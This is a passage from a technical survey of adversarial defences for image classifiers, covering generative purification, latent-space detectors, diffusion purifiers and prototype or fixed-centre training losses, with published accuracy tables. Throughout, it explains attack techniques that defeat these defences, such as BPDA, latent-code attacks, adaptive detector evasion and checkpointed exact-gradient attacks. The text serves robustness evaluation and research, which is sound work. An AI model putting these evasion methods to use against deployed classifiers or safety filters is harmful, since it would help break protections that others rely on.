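Across all four classifiers, no attack lowered accuracy with Defense-GAN by more than 4.6 points. The defence did less well on photographs of faces classified by gender, where the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered accuracy from about 95% to between 75% and 82%.

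The comparison favours Defense-GAN in two ways. First, the baseline was adversarial training against single-step FGSM, which is a much weaker defence than training against PGD. Second, the white-box attacks had to compute a gradient through all 200 steps of Defense-GAN's search. Samangouei et al. considered this difficulty an advantage and argued that the computation becomes increasingly prohibitive as the number of steps, L, grows.

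### Adversarial examples on the manifold

The Carlini-Wagner attack in these tests did not limit the size of the perturbation, so it should have succeeded every time. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that it succeeded on at most 30% of images for the weakest classifier and under 5% for the strongest. They concluded that unrolling the search had broken the gradients, a case of gradient masking.

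Their first attack avoided the search by changing the code instead of the pixels. Starting from the code of the clean image, it minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · f(G(z)),

where f is a penalty that stays high until the classifier makes a mistake. The result is an image close to x that fools the classifier and lies on the generator's manifold by construction. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. The attack succeeded on every image, in under a minute each. On average, the perturbations were 1.46 times as long as those needed to fool the undefended classifier.

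The assumption that adversarial examples lie off the manifold is therefore false for this generator. A perfect search of the latent space would return an adversarial image that the generator can produce unchanged, since its reconstruction error is zero, and the classifier would then label it incorrectly.

Even a perfect search can guarantee little, as a short calculation shows. Let r be the distance between the clean image x and its nearest generated image, and let d be the L2 length of the attacker's change.

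1. The altered image x′ is at most r + d from the old reconstruction, because x′ is d away from x and x is r away from that reconstruction.
2. The new reconstruction is the generated image nearest to x′, so it is also at most r + d from x′.
3. The old and new reconstructions can therefore be up to 2(r + d) apart.

With a perfect generator, r is zero, but the image that reaches the classifier can still move up to twice as far as the attacker moved the input. An imperfect generator can add up to 2r to that distance. Whether this changes the classifier's output depends on how robust the classifier is to such changes, and an ordinary classifier is not very robust.

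Athalye and colleagues' first attack failed against the real Defense-GAN because its imperfect search often moved the adversarial images off the points where the attack had placed them. They then used BPDA, computing the gradient as if the search left the image unchanged, and this reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%. The largest successful perturbations had an L2 length of about 4, the same length as changing every pixel by 0.14.

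The remaining 55% comes from flaws in the search. A better search would bring the system closer to the ideal version, which the attack on codes defeats every time. Ilyas and colleagues had independently built almost the same defence, found the same weakness, and added adversarial training to compensate. PixelDefend, which makes the same assumption with a different generative model, added no robustness when Athalye and colleagues combined it with an adversarially trained classifier.

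### Deep Latent Defence

A detector has an easier task than Defense-GAN because it only has to flag an adversarial image, not recover the original. An attacker can also target the detector, but sometimes does not need to. Ma and colleagues (2018) measured how training images are distributed around an input in the classifier's hidden layers, as a way to study adversarial examples rather than as a defence. When Athalye and colleagues tested the method as a defence, they ignored the detector and made images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

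In *Deep Latent Defence*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) combined a detector with an adversarially trained classifier. They hoped that adversarial training would give the detector more reliable features, and that the detector would catch attacks the training had not covered.

They attached small encoders to the classifier's early layers, three for MNIST and two for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each encoder maps its layer's output to a latent space of 10 dimensions for MNIST or 100 for SVHN. During training, a decoder feeds the result back into the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, so the encoder has to preserve what the classifier needs. A second loss arranges the classes. For two inputs whose latent representations are a distance D apart, it is

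½ D² if they belong to the same class, and ½ max(0, 1 − D)² if they do not.

The loss pulls inputs of the same class together and pushes inputs of different classes apart until the distance between them is at least 1. The decoders are not needed after training.

The system finds the ten training images nearest to the input in each latent space and counts how many have a label different from the classifier's prediction. It adds the counts from all the encoders and rejects the input if the total exceeds a threshold, which the designers set using 750 clean images. This works best in early layers, because by the later layers a successful adversarial example already resembles the class it is mistaken for.

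Zizzo and colleagues count a defence as successful if the classifier is right or the detector raises an alarm. The table reports the two separately, and its last column is the detector's gain divided by the classifier's error rate.

| Dataset and attack | Classifier alone | With detector | Share of mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 95.64% | 98.40% | 63% |
| MNIST, PGD | 91.20% | 97.56% | 72% |
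| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 11.73% | 96.10% | 96% |
| MNIST, adaptive | 92.65% | 95.62% | 40% |
| SVHN, FGSM | 65.56% | 94.59% | 84% |
| SVHN, PGD | 22.59% | 79.69% | 74% |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 3.24% | 99.41% | 99% |
| SVHN, adaptive | 28.89% | 51.32% | 32% |

The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on SVHN, except for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the L2 norm. The detector also rejected about 2% of clean MNIST images and 10% of clean SVHN images. The classifier would have misclassified roughly half of those rejected clean MNIST images and 40% of the SVHN ones.

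All the attacks in the table except the adaptive ones are grey-box, meaning the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. A white-box attacker can treat the classifier and its encoders as an ensemble and try to fool all of them. This hardly helped on MNIST, where detection performance was still 96.54%.

The adaptive attack was more effective. A vote among neighbours has no gradient, so the attacker needs a substitute. The attack first finds an image that the classifier gets wrong, then pulls the image's latent representations towards the centre of the wrong class, while PGD keeps the change within the budget. Against this attack on MNIST, adversarial training accounts for 92.65 points of the score and the detector for only 2.97. On SVHN they contribute 28.89 and 22.43 points. The detector still does better than chance there, since random alarms on 10% of inputs would catch only a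 tenth of the mistakes. But the share it caught fell from 74% to 32% once the attacker took it into account.

A better attack would probably lower these figures. The classifier got more right under the adaptive attack than under plain PGD, so an attacker could run both and keep whichever result worked for each image. The adaptive attack also aimed at class centres, but the detector uses individual training images, which a feature-matching attack could target directly. Zizzo and colleagues limited the adaptive attack to the L-infinity norm, where adversarial training helps most. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack on SVHN, the classifier alone gets only 3.24% right, so almost all of the 99.41% score comes from the detector, which that attack was not designed to evade.

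### Successors built on autoencoders

Several later defences use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder maps each image to a probability distribution over possible codes instead of a single code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from a code sampled from that distribution. A penalty during training keeps these distributions close to a standard normal distribution.

*Def-VAE* (Li, Wu and Yan, 2025) trains a VAE on clean images only and uses its latent representation both to detect adversarial inputs and to identify their original class. It reports high success rates against a range of attacks and says that the method does not depend on the attack or the classifier. Samangouei et al. made a similar claim for Defense-GAN. The claim held for the attacks they tried, but BPDA later cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%.

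*An Effective Adversarial Defense Framework* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents GRFD, which does nearly the opposite of Defense-GAN. Defense-GAN keeps the generated image and discards the difference between it and the input. GRFD treats a VAE's reconstruction as redundant, subtracts it from the original image and trains a new classifier on the difference, whereas Defense-GAN needs no retraining. Two additions are meant to make this difference robust. A small network predicts the class from the VAE's code, which makes the codes cluster by class. A second network has to classify the differences correctly while keeping the gradient of its loss in nearly the same direction when the input changes slightly.

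GRFD's reported accuracy, averaged over five attacks, was 93.69% on MNIST, 77.21% on CIFAR-10 and 58.91% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure is not comparable with the RobustBench leader's lower 75.28%, because surviving weak attacks such as FGSM raises an average over attacks but not an AutoAttack score. The five attacks were also probably weak, and none was designed for GRFD. On CIFAR-100 they lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 4.3 points from its clean level, compared with 30 points for the RobustBench leader under AutoAttack. In the same tests, an older image-cleaning network called APE-GAN scored 72.34% on CIFAR-10.

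*Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification* (Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji, 2026) presents DSVDD-AE, a defence that rejects some inputs and cleans the rest. The method fixes ten class centres at random points in a 128-dimensional latent space, then trains an autoencoder to rebuild clean images while pulling each image's code towards the centre of its class. An input's anomaly score is the squared distance from its code to the nearest centre plus a tenth of its reconstruction error. If the score is too high, the system rejects the input. Otherwise, a ResNet-18 trained on rebuilt images classifies the rebuilt version.

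They tested it on CIFAR-10 with twenty-step PGD at 8/255. The results below are for the VAE version, with a threshold that rejected 9.19% of clean images.

| Attacker | Correct answers | Detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the classifier | 68.26% | 11.08% | 79.34% |
| White-box, ignores the detector | 0.18% | 30.10% | 30.28% |
| White-box, also tries to evade the detector | 38.35% | 16.02% | 54.37% |

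The white-box total of 30.28% comes almost entirely from alarms. Setting the threshold to reject only 0.97% of clean images lowered the total to 20.13%. Rebuilding the images also lowered clean accuracy from 94.40% to 79.47%. Plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 scores higher both on clean images (85.04%) and under attack (44.28% under AutoAttack). AdMVAE, an older VAE defence with a memory of clean features, also scored higher in the same white-box test, at 37.66%.

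Trying to evade the detector made the attack less successful. Matsumura and colleagues see this as a benefit, since an attacker who must keep the code near a class centre has less freedom to cause a mistake. But an attacker can still use the plain attack, so 30.28% is the relevant figure. An attacker who tried several balances between causing a mistake and evading the detector, and kept the best result for each image, could only lower it.

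The VAE version did better than a deterministic one, which scored 11.86%, and they also think this is because its random codes disrupt the attacker's gradients. That effect is gradient masking, which attackers usually counter by averaging the gradient over many random draws. They attribute the weak detection to putting ten classes in one space, where the clusters probably lie so close together that a small perturbation moves a code into the next class without raising its anomaly score. This second explanation is more useful to designers of latent spaces.

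### Diffusion purification under exact gradients

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in defences like Defense-GAN. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It adds enough random noise to the input image to cover the attacker's pattern, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps. The model fills in the lost detail from what it has learned about natural images. The classifier receives only the resulting image and needs no retraining. Unlike a GAN's latent code, the noisy intermediate images are as large as the original.

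*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths it into a consistent direction. Diffusion purifiers also change clean images considerably, so BPDA works badly against them when it assumes that the purifier changes nothing. The same assumption works well for JPEG compression. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most designers had still treated BPDA as the strongest available attack because the exact gradient seemed to require too much computation.

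Computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps normally requires too much memory, because the network's internal values must be stored for every step. The DiffPure paper instead approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which needs little memory, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced this to 46.88% by computing the gradient in segments and adding a loss on the intermediate images.

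In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) use checkpointing to compute the exact gradient. The attack runs the purifier forwards and saves only the image and the random noise at each step. It then works backwards, reloading one saved image at a time, recomputing that step and multiplying its gradient into the running result. Memory use no longer grows with the number of steps, but the attack needs more computation. Checkpointing would also remove the memory problem for an attack on Defense-GAN's 200-step search, but it could not repair gradients that vanish during the search.

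Randomness makes these defences hard to evaluate as well as to attack. The same adversarial image may fool the classifier after one run of the purifier and not after the next, so an evaluator who stops at the first failure overstates the attack's strength. Du and colleagues instead average the classifier's output over 50 purified copies of each image. When they re-scored DiffAttack this way, DiffPure's accuracy rose to 61.57%. Their own attack, which also averages gradients over 20 random draws, lowered it to 42.75%. Clean accuracy was 93.33%.

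Two other purifiers did worse in the same test. One that removes noise in discrete steps had a robust accuracy of 35.29%, and one that uses an energy function to move images towards more probable ones had 6.08%. DiffPure is now about level with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 in robust accuracy, although the attacks differ. It is eight percentage points more accurate on clean images, but its results used a larger classifier and 50 runs of a diffusion model per image.

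Robustness scores for newer purifiers depend heavily on how they are tested. *ADBM* (2024) describes earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure as insufficient and uses checkpointing with many random draws. *NADD* (2026) warns that the adjoint method can overstate robustness, but its own tests approximate the gradient with fewer, longer purification steps. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers and PGD with averaged gradients was the stronger test. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to allow comparison with adversarial training.

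Calculating exact gradients takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack through an entire diffusion defence ran for two days on two A100 processors. It reduced average accuracy to 28.1%, while an attack that used a separate network to imitate the purifier had failed.

An attack that uses exact gradients can still stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on the web pages that AI agents look at, using exact gradients through every denoising step. When the attack continued to 180 iterations on 20 shopping pages, one purifier lost a further 15 points of accuracy and a second lost 2.5. At a perturbation budget of 128/255, which is large enough to turn any page grey, the two purifiers still scored 35% and 30%. A stronger attack would lower those scores too, unless guessing without seeing the page would do as well.

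## Prototype conformity loss and its combination with adversarial training

A designer can also train the classifier's own latent space to keep the classes apart, without adding a second model. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, did this with an extra training loss. They argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because an ordinary network places images of different classes close together in its hidden layers, so a small change to an image is enough to move its latent representation into another class's region. They attributed this closeness to the usual cross-entropy loss, which does not explicitly require distance between the classes.

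Mustafa and colleagues start from the set of all latent representations that an attacker can reach from one image within the perturbation budget. Suppose that no point in this set is further than λ from its centre. If images of different classes are always more than 2λ apart in latent space, their sets cannot overlap, and the attacker cannot turn one class into another. This is another form of the m/L condition, because λ depends on how far the encoder stretches small changes. Their loss increases the distance between classes but does not directly limit λ.

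### How the loss works

Each class j has a prototype w_j, a point in latent space that the network learns along with its weights. For an image with latent representation z and correct class y, the prototype conformity loss is

‖z − w_y‖ − average over the other classes j of ( ‖z − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖ ).

Reducing this loss pulls z towards its own prototype, pushes it away from the others and moves the prototypes apart. If z is at distance 2 from its own prototype and 8 from every other one, and the prototypes are 9 apart, the loss is 2 − (8 + 9) = −15.

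The loss has no lower bound. Multiplying every representation and prototype by ten lowers it from −15 to −150 but, like any such scaling, leaves the certified radius m/L unchanged. Training can therefore reduce the loss partly by scaling up the latent space, without making the model more robust.

Mustafa and colleagues applied the loss at three depths. For colour images they used ResNet-110, whose convolutional layers form three main groups. They attached the loss to the outputs of the second and third groups and to the fully connected layer that follows, using small side branches where needed. They trained the network for 200 epochs on cross-entropy alone and then for 300 on both losses.

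Accuracy under PGD depended strongly on which layers the loss was applied to. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, it was 13.56% with the loss on the fully connected layer alone, 20.70% with the third group added and 27.23% with all three. Applying the loss only to the first layer left PGD accuracy at 0.01% and cut clean accuracy from 90.80% to 74.30%.

### The published results

The table shows accuracy under PGD on five datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each pair gives the white-box result and then the black-box result. In the black-box setting, the attacker built adversarial examples against a different network, VGG-19.

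| Dataset and budget | Ordinary training | Prototype loss | Prototype loss and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0% / 11.9% | 19.9% / 69.5% | 39.8% / 80.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0% / 26.0% | 20.3% / 76.3% | 40.7% / 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | 0.01% / 29.1% | 27.2% / 76.4% | 46.7% / 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.03 | 0.17% / 30.7% | 25.9% / 62.8% | 36.1% / 66.7% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | 9.6% / 21.5% | 33.7% / 70.1% | 47.7% / 89.3% |

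On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.02, the loss alone kept 39.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 48.5% for Mądry's adversarially trained network and 58.5% for the loss combined with adversarial training. Mustafa and colleagues left Mądry's network out of their MNIST comparison. According to Croce and Hein, Mądry's MNIST network keeps 88.50% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3, more than twice the combination's 39.8% under the weaker PGD attack.

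Adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 90.45% to 91.89%, which is also odd, because it normally lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points. The adversarial examples used in training may have been too weak to force any trade-off.

Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found that iterated attacks were stronger than FGSM, white-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones, and large enough budgets reduced accuracy to zero. They also ran an adaptive attack on the sum of the cross-entropy and prototype losses, with access to the learned prototypes. It lowered accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 only from 27.2% to 27.09% without adversarial training, and from 46.7% to 44.75% with it.

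### The AutoAttack result

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the publicly released ResNet-110 at 8/255. As reported earlier, its robust accuracy was 0.28%, against a published 32.32%. That is 28 of the 10,000 test images. The four attacks separately left these accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 8.16% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 1.13% |
| Targeted FAB | 0.71% |
| Square Attack | 33.91% |

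APGD-CE alone accounts for 24 of the 32 lost points. It uses the same loss as ordinary PGD but takes 100 steps, whereas Mustafa and colleagues used ten, each a tenth of the budget ε. Their attack could therefore move a pixel value by at most ε, half the width of its permitted range from −ε to +ε. Such a short search would also explain why changing the loss in the adaptive attack made so little difference.

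Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was much less effective than the three white-box attacks. The released model therefore passes the black-box test for gradient masking here too, even though it has almost no robustness.

Croce and Hein do not say in their table whether this model had adversarial training. Its clean accuracy of 89.16% and published score of 32.32% are closer to those of the version without it, so the collapse probably applies to the prototype loss on its own. The 46.7% for the combination still comes from the ten-step attack.

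For the released network, the gap means that adversarial examples existed within the perturbation budget for nearly every image, and the original attack had failed to find them. However far apart the loss had pushed the classes in latent space, the encoder could still map a slightly altered image to the wrong class's region.

### Separation without robustness, and robustness without separation

Adversarial training addresses this weakness directly by training the encoder on altered images. Extra separation between classes might then help more, because altering an image no longer moves its representation as far. But networks often separate their classes even without a loss term designed to do so. Late in training, the representations of each class tend to shrink towards a single point while the class centres spread out evenly, a pattern known as neural collapse.

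*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) reports that plain adversarial training produces strong neural collapse on both clean and perturbed images, while TRADES produces none. The published TRADES network nevertheless scored nine points higher than Mądry's under AutoAttack, so a network can evidently be robust without neural collapse.

The same experiments included classifiers that label an image by its nearest neighbours in the features of a chosen layer. With features from early layers, these classifiers could be highly robust even when the network had only ordinary training. In such networks robustness fell quickly from layer to layer, which suggests that it is lost as the image passes through the encoder, not in the final arrangement of the classes.

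### Adv-DPNP

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, combined prototypes with adversarial training in Adv-DPNP. In most prototype methods, the class centres and the final layer's weights are separate and can diverge, but Adv-DPNP uses one vector per class for both. The logit of a class is the inner product of its prototype with the latent representation, divided by a constant. All prototypes have the same fixed length, which stops training from inflating the distances between them.

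The training loss has four parts:

- cross-entropy on clean and adversarial images
- a penalty on the squared distance between each representation and its own prototype
- a term that pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival, most strongly when the two are close
- the Kullback–Leibler term from TRADES

Clean images update both the encoder and the prototypes. The cross-entropy and distance terms for adversarial images update only the encoder, so attacks cannot shift the prototypes during training. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues criticise earlier methods, including that of Mustafa and colleagues, for letting adversarial examples move the prototypes.

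Every method in the table uses a ResNet-18 and the same training schedule. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on images the network already misclassifies, and AT-HE is adversarial training with hypersphere embedding, explained below.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.78% / 48.20% | 57.91% / 24.98% |
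| AT-HE | 80.28% / 47.29% | 57.11% / 25.73% |
| TRADES | 81.38% / 49.00% | 57.99% / 25.06% |
| MART | 79.60% / 48.18% | 53.64% / 25.61% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% / 49.18% | 59.77% / 25.39% |

Adv-DPNP gained 0.98 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 0.41 on CIFAR-100, where AT-HE and MART did better. TRADES is the fairer comparison because Adv-DPNP includes its main term. Adv-DPNP's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.18 points higher than that of TRADES, a difference of 18 test images. Clean accuracy improved more, by 3.25 points over TRADES.

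The latent space changed far more than the robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the smallest angle between any two class centres was 64.9° with adversarial training, 74.1° with TRADES and 94.5° with Adv-DPNP. The largest possible value for ten classes is 96.4°, so Adv-DPNP was close to the maximum. Under attack, the ratio of within-class to between-class spread was 0.254 for TRADES and 0.084 for Adv-DPNP, but Adv-DPNP classified only 18 more images correctly.

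An undefended network in the same tests had a smallest angle of 75.5°, wider than with either adversarial training or TRADES. Its ratio on clean images, 0.029, was also the best. Under attack, the ratio rose to 0.597, the worst, and robust accuracy was 0%. Class separation on clean images is therefore a very weak indicator of robustness.

### Hypersphere embedding and angular penalties

Hypersphere embedding scales each latent representation and each class's weight vector to length 1, so every logit is the cosine of the angle between them, multiplied by a constant. Inflating the latent space therefore has no effect. Pang and colleagues added hypersphere embedding to adversarial training in 2020. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) added two penalties in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-Based Regularizations* and called the result Angular-AT.

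Their compactness penalty is the square of the angle between an adversarial image's representation and the weight vector of its correct class. Their separation penalty pushes each class's weight vector away from the closest weight vector of another class, measured by angle.

They tested a WideResNet-34-10, a wider network than ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
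|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.28% | 55.96% | 51.80% |
| The same with hypersphere embedding | 86.19% | 59.36% | 51.65% |
| TRADES | 84.62% | 56.48% | 53.06% |
| TRADES with hypersphere embedding | 82.98% | 61.34% | 52.11% |
| Angular-AT | 86.52% | 64.01% | 52.69% |

Angular-AT appears eight points better than adversarial training under PGD, but its gain under AutoAttack is only 0.89 points, which leaves it 0.37 points behind TRADES. Hypersphere embedding without the new penalties raised both PGD scores and lowered both AutoAttack scores. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, Angular-AT scored 25.32% under AutoAttack, compared with 23.89% for adversarial training and 24.65% for TRADES.

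Fakorede and colleagues also tested the penalties separately and together on CIFAR-10, averaging over four training runs. With neither penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.97%. The separation penalty alone raised it to 51.15%, which is within the variation between runs. The compactness penalty alone raised it to 53.10%, but the two together raised it only to 52.69%.

The penalty on adversarial images was the useful one. It keeps each image's representation close to its correct class, limiting how far an attack can move it, which is the role of L in the ratio m/L. The separation penalty, which only rearranges the class weights, added about one point against PGD but did not help against AutoAttack.

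### Activation amplification and attenuation

A3, the June 2026 method of Gonçalves and colleagues mentioned earlier, assigns no positions to the classes. It learns which channels of a late hidden layer to weaken. A small linear layer reads the average value in each channel and marks some of the channels. If s₁ is the total size of all the activations and s₂ the total in the marked channels, the module computes

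f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).

It then multiplies the marked channels by 1 − f and the rest by f. With s₁ = 1,000 and s₂ = 100, f is about 0.67, so the marked channels keep a third of their strength and the others keep two thirds.

During training, the module also produces an amplified version by multiplying the same channels by 1 + f and 2 − f. One extra loss requires the network to do better on an adversarial image with attenuation than on the clean image with amplification. Another pulls the logits of the attenuated adversarial image towards those of the attenuated clean image and away from the amplified ones. After training, the network applies only attenuation.

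Gonçalves and colleagues report gains over adversarial training under AutoAttack on every dataset they tried. ResNet-18 gained 3.10 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.83 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in addition to the 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 given earlier. On CIFAR-10, adding A3 to TRADES gave a gain of 2.29 points, and adding it to MART gave 1.41. These gains are larger than those of Adv-DPNP and Angular-AT.

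When they switched the module off after training, the CIFAR-10 network scored 51.56% under twenty-step PGD and 46.72% under AutoAttack, both 2.44 points above the baseline. Switching it back on added 7.1 points under PGD but only 0.56 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under AutoAttack therefore comes from how the network was trained, while the rescaling itself mainly hinders PGD.

### How large the gains are

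The table shows the CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255 or 0.031. The last two columns give the gain in points over the baselines in the same paper.

| Method and network | Robust accuracy | Over adversarial training | Over TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-DPNP, ResNet-18 | 49.18% | +0.98 | +0.18 |
| Angular-AT, WideResNet-34-10 | 52.69% | +0.89 | −0.37 |
| A3, ResNet-18 | 47.28% | +3.00 | +0.30 |
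| A3, WideResNet-34-10 | 51.62% | +3.44 | +2.29 |

The baselines differ between papers by more than the methods improve on them. Plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 scored 48.20% in the tests by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues but 44.28% in those by Gonçalves and colleagues, who used the same batch size, initial learning rate and training budget. One difference is how long training continued after the first cut in the learning rate, which was 25 rounds for Gonçalves and colleagues and ten for Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit after this cut, which may explain much of the gap.

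As a result, A3 on a ResNet-18 scores lower than Zarei Sabzevar's network with no latent defence. On a WideResNet-34-10, it scores slightly lower than Fakorede's plain baseline of 51.80%. Adding A3 to TRADES on ResNet-18 gives 49.27%, about the same as Adv-DPNP. Some of A3's apparent advantage could disappear with a better training schedule, and only a test of all three methods under one schedule would show whether it does.

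The prototype conformity loss had a similar problem. Mustafa and colleagues reported 48.5% accuracy for Mądry's network under PGD at a budget of 0.02. In tests by Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, plain adversarial training had 62.09% accuracy at the larger budget of 6/255 (about 0.0235). That is also higher than the 58.5% that Mustafa and colleagues reported for their combined method at 0.02.

Croce and Hein also independently tested a similar method by Mao and colleagues, who trained a WideResNet-34-10 on adversarial examples with an added metric-learning loss. This loss draws representations of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The network kept 47.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3.4 points more than Mądry's network of the same design, but again different teams trained the two networks in separate runs.

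### Attacks on the latent losses

Besides Mustafa and colleagues, only Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues attacked their own latent loss. Running PGD on the full Adv-DPNP loss lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.68% to 53.39%, still four points above the AutoAttack result. Neither team tried a feature-matching attack that selects one wrong class and pulls the representation towards that class's prototype. Mustafa and colleagues' adaptive attack used the average distance to all the wrong prototypes, so on CIFAR-10 it pulled the representation in nine different directions at once.

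This omission matters less for Adv-DPNP and Angular-AT because their logits are inner products or cosines with the class vectors, so an attack that raises a wrong class's logit already turns the representation towards that class's vector. AutoAttack does this for nine wrong classes in turn.

Gonçalves and colleagues checked A3 for the usual signs of gradient masking and found none, but they did not attack its ranking or contrastive loss or try to make the module mark the wrong channels. Its accuracy on a ResNet-18 falls from 57.01% under 100 steps of PGD to 47.28% under AutoAttack, so even 100 steps of PGD miss many adversarial examples, and an attack built for the module might find more.

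## Max-Mahalanobis centres fixed before training

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) placed the class centres as far apart as possible before training and kept them fixed, unlike learned prototypes, which move during training. They trained only the encoder, to map each image to the centre of its class. The head needs no training because it only picks the nearest centre. The name "Max-Mahalanobis" comes from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to the spread of a distribution. Here it is the same as ordinary distance because every class has the same spread in every direction.

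### The argument against softmax cross-entropy

Pang and colleagues started from a theoretical result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018), who showed that a classifier can need far more training images to be robust than to be accurate. Pang's team could not add images to CIFAR-10, so they proposed packing the latent representations of the existing ones more densely. They hoped each image would then have enough close neighbours for the network to learn a robust answer around it.

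They argued that cross-entropy does not produce this packing because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Suppose an image belongs to class y, and class r has the highest logit among the wrong classes. In an ordinary network, the latent points where the logit of y exceeds that of r by a given amount form a plane. The loss keeps falling as the representation moves away from r's side, so the encoder can scatter a class over a huge region. The images are also divided among more regions, one for each pair of true class and highest-scoring wrong class. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in a thousand classes, which gives 1,300 images per class but only 1.3 per pair.

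Their replacement is the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss,

½ ‖z − μ_y‖²,

where z is the latent representation and μ_y the fixed centre of the correct class. All points with the same loss ℓ lie on a sphere of radius √(2ℓ) around the centre, and the sphere shrinks as the loss falls. In d dimensions, the density of a given number of images at loss ℓ grows in proportion to 1/ℓ^((d−1)/2).

An older method, center loss, uses the same squared distance but lets the centres move during training. It also needs cross-entropy, because otherwise training could reduce the loss to zero by mapping every image to one point and moving every centre there, which is impossible when the centres are fixed.

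The argument is weakest where it infers robustness from density. Mapping a class's 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images into a small ball in latent space adds no information about the images that lie between them in pixel space. An adversarial example is one of those other images, and the encoder can map it anywhere in latent space.

### The geometry of the centres

All K centres have the same length C, and the designer wants the smallest angle between any two of them to be as large as possible. The algorithm builds them one coordinate at a time:

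1. Put the first centre at (1, 0, 0, …).
2. For each later centre, choose its coordinates in order, so that its inner product with each earlier centre is exactly −1/(K−1).
3. Use the next coordinate to bring its length up to 1, and leave the rest at zero.
4. When all K centres are in place, multiply them by C.

With three classes, step 2 gives the second centre a first coordinate of −1/2, and step 3 gives it a second coordinate of √(3/4) ≈ 0.866. The third centre is (−1/2, −0.866), so the three points form an equilateral triangle. In general, the centres form a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far from one another. It fits in any latent space with at least K − 1 dimensions.

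No other arrangement does better. The squared length of the sum of all the centres equals KC² plus the inner products of all K(K−1) ordered pairs, and it cannot be negative. The average inner product is therefore at least −C²/(K−1), so the largest one is too. In the simplex every pair has exactly this value. The squared distance between two centres is then

C² + C² + 2C²/(K−1) = 2C² · K/(K−1),

and the distance is C√(2K/(K−1)). Pang and colleagues used C = 10, which gives the distances in the table.

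| Classes | Shape | Angle between centres | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ends of a line segment | 180° | 20.0 |
| 3 | Equilateral triangle | 120° | 17.3 |
| 4 | Regular tetrahedron | 109.5° | 16.3 |
| 10 | Simplex in 9 dimensions | 96.4° | 14.9 |
| 100 | Simplex in 99 dimensions | 90.6° | 14.2 |

As the number of classes grows, the angle between centres approaches a right angle, which is roughly the angle between random directions in a high-dimensional space. Careful placement therefore matters less for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10.

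With ten classes, a representation at its centre has a latent margin of half the distance between centres, about 7.45. The largest change allowed by the 8/255 budget on CIFAR-10 has an L2 length of about 1.74. By the m/L rule, proving robustness over the whole budget would require the encoder to stretch changes by a factor of less than 7.45/1.74 ≈ 4.3. The loss does not enforce this limit, and choosing a larger C only rescales the latent space.

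A simplex also puts all class centres the same distance apart, so cat is as far from dog as from lorry. Pang and colleagues acknowledged that this may not suit datasets with related classes. For CIFAR-100, they suggested placing 20 centres for its broad groups, then five class centres close around each. They also described a softer loss that lets the centres move slightly from their assigned positions, but left both ideas for later experiments.

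### Published results

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-32 under a 50-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The third row is an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which uses the same fixed centres but trains with a softmax.

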